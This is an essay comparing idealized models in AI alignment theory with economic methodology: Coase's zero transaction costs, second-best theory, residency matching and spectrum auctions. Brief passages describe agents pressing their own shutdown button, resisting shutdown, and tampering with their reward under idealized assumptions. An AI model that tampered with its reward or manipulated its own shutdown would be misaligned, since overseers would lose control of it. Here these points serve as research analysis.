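Debate is still one of the better examples of theory and experiment working together. The design came from an idealized model, people who tried to use it discovered what the model had left out, and theorists then dealt with the omission in a more realistic model. The human trials needed no advanced AI, so researchers could have run them before proving anything, but they came second because the theory had supplied the idea to test.

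### When AI can prove the theorems

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In agent foundations, Claude models had already written most of the code for the results about DUPOC and CUPOD. This weakens the objection that theory is too slow to matter, although the same systems also speed up AI development.

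But the Riemann hypothesis was unusually well defined. Bernhard Riemann had stated it exactly, so everyone knew what a proof would have to show. Researchers in agent foundations usually lack an exact statement of the problem. Altair acknowledges that the field is still working out which mathematical objects to study. Nobody can ask an AI system to prove that a language model is corrigible until someone has defined corrigibility in a way that applies to language models.

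Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions fit a real system. The original theorem about debate is true, so an AI prover checking it in 2018 would not have caught the mistake, which was to expect real debaters to behave like debaters with unlimited computing power.

Easily produced proofs could still help theorists discard bad definitions. In 2015 Soares and colleagues worked out by hand that their shutdown rule would reward an agent for pressing its own shutdown button after bad luck. An AI prover could look for similar flaws in hundreds of proposed rules. Many rules might pass, each with correct theorems about a different ideal agent. Researchers would still have to test a trained network to find out which of them describes it.

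## The same argument in economics

Economists have argued for seventy years over whether people can learn about the real world from a model with false assumptions. In their standard models, people know every price, calculate without effort and never make a mistake. Economists have therefore long assumed effortless computation, and they have had time to see when assumptions like it do harm.

The best-known defence of such models is *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953). Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true, not by whether its assumptions do. He compared businesses to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls, though he has probably never seen those equations. Businesses behave as if they had calculated how to maximize profit, because those that fall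 far short go bankrupt. Friedman also claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains a great deal with very little and so has to leave out most of the world.

In both of Friedman's examples, a process pushes behaviour towards the ideal. The market removes badly run firms, and the billiard player has practised for years. The equations would be useless for predicting a beginner's shots. For AI, the corresponding process is training, and researchers disagree about whether it pushes networks towards anything like AIXI.

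Friedman's standard is also hard for idealized models in alignment to meet, because few of them have produced a testable prediction. A theorist can still quote Friedman selectively, since his essay supports several positions. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, calls the essay a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients.

### Three kinds of false assumption

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption. A *negligibility* assumption is that some factor has too little effect to matter, as when a physicist ignores air resistance on a cannonball dropped from a tower. A *domain* assumption limits where the theory applies, for example to objects falling in a vacuum. A *heuristic* assumption simplifies the first step of a longer calculation. For example, Newton began with a single planet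 circling the sun and added the pull of the other planets later.

Friedman's slogan is plainly wrong about domain assumptions. The more rarely such an assumption holds, the less the theory covers.

"Computation is free" can be an assumption of any of these kinds. As a negligibility assumption, it means that an agent with limited computing power would behave in much the same way, at least in the respect the theorist is studying. Whether this is true depends on the theorem. Two FairBots that search only proofs of limited length can still cooperate, so the assumption does little harm in their case, apart from ignoring the time the search takes. But a predictor that comes extremely close to Solomonoff's on average can lose most of the guarantee that Solomonoff's has.

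As a domain assumption, unlimited computing power restricts a theory to machines that don't exist. Impossibility results can still be relevant to real machines, as Turing's result on halting is.

Most advocates of unbounded analysis treat unlimited computation as a heuristic assumption, one that simplifies a problem at first and is dropped later, as when Shannon moved from a perfect chess player to a practical one. Such an assumption is only justified if somebody eventually drops it. Researchers have done that for AI debate but not for reflective oracles.

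Theorists can easily shift from one kind of assumption to another under criticism. A theorist might claim that AIXI predicts how very capable agents will behave, then say when challenged that the theorem covers only ideal agents, and finally call the model a first step. Each position is defensible, but only the original claim was a prediction about real systems.

### Coase's world without transaction costs

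The closest economic parallel to free computation is free bargaining. In the 1950s most economists agreed with Arthur Pigou that when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the government should tax the factory or make it pay for the damage. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that this conclusion did not follow from their own theory, which assumed that making a deal costs nothing.

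Ronald Coase's example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. The crop losses below are his and assume a crop price of $1 a ton. He gave no figures for what each animal earns the rancher, so those in the last column are made up.

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss | Loss caused by the last steer | Rancher's profit on the last steer, before damages |
|---|---|---|---|
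| 1 | $1 | $1 | $5 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $4 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $2 |

Suppose the law makes the rancher pay for the damage. The third steer would earn $2 and cost $3, so the rancher stops at two.

If the rancher instead owes nothing, the third steer is worth $2 to the rancher but costs the farmer $3. The farmer can offer the rancher $2.50 to give it up, which leaves each of them 50 cents better off, so the rancher again keeps two. If the third steer earned $4, the rancher would keep it under either law, since the farmer would never pay more than $3 to remove it. The law determines who pays whom, but it doesn't change the size of the herd.

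Bargaining can also find solutions that a simple charge for damage would miss. In another of Coase's examples, a piece of land produces a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, and cattle destroy $3 of the crop. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting. But the rancher would pay up to $3 for the farmer to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. They make a deal, which avoids spending $10 to grow a crop that would be worth only $9 after the damage.

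Coase then put back the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Suppose these come to $2 for a deal over the third steer. Removing the steer saves the farmer $3 and costs the rancher $2, a joint gain of only $1, so the deal is no longer worth making. A rancher who owes nothing now keeps three steers, while one who must pay for damage keeps two, so the law now affects what people produce. A deal over smoke that drifts across a whole city would involve thousands of people. Coase thought government regulation might do better than the market in such a case, though he did not assume it would.

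This second step was the purpose of the exercise. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase called the result for a world where bargaining costs nothing a "stepping stone" to the study of economies where bargaining is costly. He had argued in 1937 that companies exist because giving an employee instructions is often cheaper than negotiating every task. If bargaining cost nothing, companies would be unnecessary. By assuming the cost is zero, an economist can see which parts of the real economy depend on it.

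Musgrave's three kinds do not quite cover this use of a false assumption. Coase used the model with zero transaction costs as a comparison, without claiming that the costs were negligible or trying to describe a place where they were zero.

Coase's reasoning also applies to computation. Limited computation makes it difficult to trust a successor, decide in advance which programs are worth trying, and find the false step in a long argument. On this reading, the idealized models help researchers identify which alignment problems come from limits on computation. Those problems then have to be studied with the limits in place.

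### What economists did with the theorem

Many economists kept assuming zero transaction costs, though Coase wanted them to stop. George Stigler, his colleague at Chicago, named Coase's result for that case the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) counted almost 1,400 citations of the theorem in a large collection of economics journals up to 2014, and nearly 4,900 in law journals. Yet about two-thirds of Coase's original article compared real institutions, all of which cost something to run.

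Coase eventually complained, in a 1988 book that Fox quotes in *The real Coase theorems*, that people call a world without transaction costs "Coasian". He wrote that it was the world of modern economic theory and "one which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave". In 1981 he had compared studying such a world to predicting the future from the entrails of a goose, according to Medema (2011), in *The Coase Theorem*.

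The theorem was never entirely clear. Medema lists more than a dozen versions, some of which contradict others. In most versions, free bargaining leads to an efficient result, and in many the result is also the same whoever holds the legal rights. The second claim requires further assumptions about wealth. A poor family may be unable to pay a factory $10,000 a year to stop its smoke, but if the family owned the right to clean air, it might refuse to sell that right to the factory for the same sum. The law then determines whether the air is clean, even if bargaining is free.

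The original insight also probably did not require a formal model. Coase used arithmetic and English court cases, and came to the idea while studying how the US government allocated radio frequencies. Ralph Turvey, a former student of his, had published a very similar result in 1957. But Coase did change minds with the simplified world. When the editor of the *Journal of Law and Economics* and several Chicago economists objected to an early version, he defended it at the editor's house. Stigler later described a vote of twenty to one against Coase at the start of the evening and twenty-one to none in favour at the end. Medema reports that nobody voted, though Coase agreed that the story captured the mood.

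### When meeting more conditions makes things worse

A real system may not improve as it comes to resemble the ideal, though many people hope it will. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for economies in 1956. According to their *theorem of the second best*, if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, the best outcome still available will generally violate some of the others too.

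A polluting monopoly is a standard example. Suppose a chemical costs $2 a ton to make, each ton does $5 of damage to the neighbours, and at a price of *p* dollars buyers want 12 − *p* tons. The ideal requires that firms compete and that they pay for the damage. Suppose the government can't make them pay.

A monopolist makes the most profit by charging $7 and selling 5 tons. The profit is $25, buyers gain $12.50 (the difference between what the chemical is worth to them and what they pay), and the neighbours lose $25, for a net gain to society of $12.50. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition pushes the price down to $2 and sales up to 10 tons. Buyers now gain $50, firms make no profit, and the neighbours lose $50, so society's net gain falls to zero even though the economy meets one more condition of the ideal.

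Economists have disagreed about what to do with this result. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when policymakers know too little to find the best compromise, they should follow the rules for the ideal case wherever they can. Lipsey (2012) rejected this as a general policy in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, because the effect of any one change depends on the circumstances. Lipsey (2007) had already objected, in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, that general rules for gradual improvement often come from models that make false assumptions and include only a few of the economy's real distortions. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes the whole approach more harshly, as an exercise in filling "imaginary economic boxes".

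Lipsey and Lancaster were writing about economies, but the underlying mathematics applies to any maximization under an extra constraint, which is a reason to be careful with ideal agents. An ideal agent has the right goal, accurate beliefs and perfect planning. If developers cannot yet give a system the right goal, making it a better planner may do harm, as happened with the reward maximizers in Carey's tests of quantilizers. Similarly, a longer horizon brings an agent closer to AIXI, but under the assumptions of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne it also makes it worthwhile for the agent to tamper with its reward.

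A proof that an ideal agent is safe gives no assurance about an agent that meets only nine of the ideal's ten conditions, and that agent may even be more dangerous than one that meets five. The theorem does not imply, however, that resembling an ideal is always bad.

### From a matching theorem to the hospitals

The assignment of new doctors to American hospitals is one of the clearest successes of idealized theory in economics. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley studied how to pair two groups, such as workers and firms, when each member ranks the members of the other group. They called a matching *stable* if no worker and firm both prefer each other to their assigned matches. An unstable matching tends not to last, because a worker and firm who prefer each other can make a private deal.

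Gale and Shapley's procedure always finds a stable matching. Each worker applies to her favourite firm. A firm with one job holds the best application it has received and rejects the others. Every rejected worker applies to the next firm on her list, and firms drop applications they are holding if better ones arrive. This continues until there are no new applications. If a worker ends up preferring another firm to her own, she must have applied there earlier and lost to someone the firm liked better, so the firm has no reason to make a deal with her.

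The outcome can depend on who applies to whom. Suppose there are two doctors, Ann, who prefers City Hospital, and Bob, who prefers Lake Hospital, but City prefers Bob and Lake prefers Ann. If the doctors apply, both get their first choice, and if the hospitals make the offers, both hospitals get theirs. Both results are stable. In simple markets, the version in which workers apply gives every worker the best job she could have in any stable matching, and she can't do better by lying about her preferences.

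American hospitals had been using an equivalent procedure since 1951, eleven years before anyone proved these results. In the 1940s they had competed for students by hiring earlier and earlier, until students typically signed contracts two years before the job began. The hospitals then set up a central clearing house, now the National Resident Matching Program. By the 1990s it filled about 20,000 jobs a year, and many students suspected that it favoured hospitals and rewarded those who misstated their preferences. In 1995 its board commissioned a new design, which *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes in detail.

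The theory covered a much simpler market than the one for doctors. Some doctors were married to each other and wanted two jobs in the same area. Others needed a first-year job to go with a second-year one. Some hospitals passed unfilled positions to other programmes, and a few would only take an even number of doctors. As a result, Roth and Peranson write, "none of the theorems applies directly to the medical market", although many of the counterexamples did.

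Couples can make stability impossible. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have one job each. Dana and Eli are a couple who will take jobs only if Dana works at North and Eli at South. Fay is single and prefers North to South. North prefers Dana to Fay, and South prefers Fay to Eli. If the couple get both jobs, South replaces Eli with Fay. Dana then leaves North, and Fay moves there. South is now empty, so the couple can apply again, and North replaces Fay with Dana. This returns everyone to the start, and no other arrangement is stable either.

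Roth and Peranson therefore built a procedure that adds applicants one at a time and repairs each instability as it appears, with a check for endless loops like this one. The theory suggested the general plan but left many details open, such as whether to process couples before or after single people. To settle them, the designers tested different versions on the preferences that applicants and hospitals had submitted in earlier years. Every version they tried found a stable matching, and processing couples last produced the fewest loops.

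They then compared the new procedure, in which doctors apply, with the old one on five years of data. Only between 14 and 21 applicants a year, about 0.1% of the total, would have received a different job. In a simple market, all of them would have preferred the new result, but in the real one up to nine a year would have done worse, because one doctor's move to a better job could create a need for a second position and so push somebody else out. The separate match for thoracic surgeons had none of these complications, and the theory's prediction held exactly. Over five years, the new procedure would have changed the jobs of four surgeons, all for the better.

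The theory also made it practical to look for people who could gain by lying. Someone who ranks 15 hospitals can put them in more than a trillion orders, far too many to test for every applicant. But in a simple market, any applicant who can gain by lying can gain just as much by cutting the end off an honest list, which leaves only a handful of lists to try. Nobody had proved this for a market with couples, so Roth and Peranson first checked how closely the simple theory fitted such a market. That theory predicts that the choices a doctor lists below the job she gets don't affect the outcome. When they deleted those choices, the results changed for only four of more than 60,000 applicants.

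The two procedures differed so little because each doctor interviews at only a few hospitals. Interviews take time and money, which the basic theory ignored. Simulations showed that when doctors' lists stay short, the number of stable outcomes shrinks as the market grows. If interviews had been free and every doctor had ranked every hospital, the choice of procedure would have mattered far more. As in Coase's example, the designers could explain the real market only after they included the cost of interviews.

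The new procedure went into use in March 1998, so this theory clearly passes the test of use. The theory does less well on whether practitioners would have found the procedure anyway, since hospital administrators had found the basic version first. But they lacked an explanation of whom it favoured and when participants could safely be honest about their preferences, which Gale and Shapley's approach supplied. The theory also had an advantage over AIXI or a logical inductor. It simplified people's preferences but did not assume unlimited computation, so its procedure could already run on an ordinary computer.

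### The spectrum auctions

Theorists often cite a second success from the same decade, the sale of radio frequencies by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Coase had recommended a market for frequencies in 1959, but for decades the commission gave licences away, first after hearings and later by lottery. Congress allowed auctions in 1993. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences for about $617 million.

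New Zealand had already shown how a textbook design could go wrong. In 1990 it began to sell licences by sealed bids, with the highest bidder paying the second-highest bid. In theory, this encourages everyone to bid what a licence is worth to them. But there were few bidders and no minimum price, and the economist John McMillan reported that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6.

The American problem was harder, because licences for neighbouring areas can be worth more together. Suppose a phone company values one city at $100 million, a second at $50 million and the pair at $200 million. To win both it may have to bid more than $100 million for the first, and it will lose money if it then fails to get the second. Most auction theory was about the sale of a single item, and nobody had proved which rules were best for this case. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling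 all the licences at once over several rounds of rising bids, so that companies could watch the prices and change their plans. An extra rule stopped companies from sitting out the early rounds to hide their intentions. Charles Plott and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested designs and software on volunteers in a laboratory.

Some economists called the result a triumph of game theory. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova disagreed in *Making Models Count* (2008). She pointed out that the designers could not deduce the rules from any model, because the real auction violated the models' assumptions and the rules affected one another in ways that no model covered. On her account, a model supplies an incomplete claim that a certain rule causes a certain behaviour under some conditions, and experimenters had to find out what those conditions were. The philosopher Francesco Guala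 also gave much of the credit to laboratory experiments. Defenders of the theory reply that without it nobody would have known which rules to test.

This dispute is hard to settle because theory and experiment both shaped the same product. The medical match provides better evidence, since its designers could compare the theory with years of real data and with the surgeons' simpler market. Alexandrova's account does fit Thornley's work in alignment, where only experiments could show how closely the behavior of trained models matched the theory.

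### Fables, credible worlds and mathiness

Few of these disputes are about whether the mathematics is correct. Ariel Rubinstein, a game theorist known for a model of bargaining, compares economic models to fables. A good fable can teach people something about life, but it shouldn't be expected to provide a forecast or detailed advice. On this view, idealized models can provide concepts but little else.

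Robert Sugden is more hopeful. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), he discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins of two kinds sit on a board and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences lead to sharply separated neighbourhoods. Sugden thinks people learn from such a model much as they learn about one city by studying another. He treats the step from the model to the world as an ordinary generalization, which is reasonable if the model describes a world that could be real. This defence supports AIXI much less than it supports Schelling's model, because no possible machine can run AIXI.

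In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik argues that the important question is which assumptions are *critical*, meaning that replacing them with more realistic ones would substantially change the conclusion. A minimum wage reduces employment in a model where many employers compete for workers, but it can increase employment in a model with a single dominant employer. Competition is therefore a critical assumption when predicting the effect of a minimum wage, and an economist has to find out which model fits a particular town. Rodrik's test also works well for alignment. For example, unlimited computation was a critical assumption in the original theorem about AI debate.

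In 2015 Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for work on economic growth, criticized what he called *mathiness*, writing that mixes words and symbols but links them so loosely that readers take a formal result for a claim about the world. He complained, for example, that two economists had put an input called "location" into their equations without explaining it well enough to give the word a meaning. Words such as "goal", "reward" and "power" carry the same risk in alignment, because they have exact definitions in the theorems and looser ones in discussions of chatbots. Turner's objection to the way people cite the theorem on power is about this shift in meaning.

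While the arguments continued, economists changed what they published. Daniel Hamermesh sampled three leading journals at roughly ten-year intervals. Pure theory fell from about 58% of the articles in 1983 to 19% in 2011. Over the same period, articles using data the economists had collected themselves rose from about 2% to 34%, and experiments rose from under 1% to 8%. Cheaper computers and better data explain much of this change, so it isn't proof that the theory was wrong. In many of the newer articles, economists still rely on theory to decide what to measure. Coase had asked for this kind of change in 1991, when he complained of "elegant but sterile theorizing" and was helping to set up a large collection of business contracts for researchers to study.

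### Where the comparison fails

Economists could always observe markets and people. Coase had court records and the history of broadcasting, the designers of the medical match had lists from tens of thousands of doctors, and Plott could pay students to bid. When Soares and Fallenstein set out their research plan in 2014, no AI agent was capable enough to resist shutdown or approve its own successor. Alignment theorists could have studied people, companies and simple learning programs, but it was reasonable to doubt how much they would learn from them. The scarcity of early tests is therefore weaker evidence against alignment theorists than it would be against economists. Developers have since released many capable agents, so theorists now have less excuse for avoiding tests.

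The AI systems that researchers can observe also change faster, so a finding about one language model may not hold for the next. By contrast, people in 1998 chose jobs in much the same way as people in 1988, so old lists were a good guide to how a new procedure would work.

Mistakes in market design can also usually be corrected. The medical match takes place every year, so its rules can be revised, and when winning bidders in a later spectrum auction could not pay, the government could sell licences again. Alignment theorists worry most about failures that nobody would get a chance to repair. This makes guarantees more valuable in alignment than in economics, but it does not make the available ones more reliable.

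Economists have to take people as they are and can only change the rules around them. Coase observed that stock exchanges, a favourite example of nearly perfect markets, work as they do because detailed regulations control what members may trade and when. AI developers can also choose what an agent remembers, what it sees and which program makes its final decision. Thornley's reward requires an agent that can't remember its earlier choices, and the experimenters could build one. Developers may therefore be able to make an assumption true if it concerns memory or access, but they cannot make computation free.
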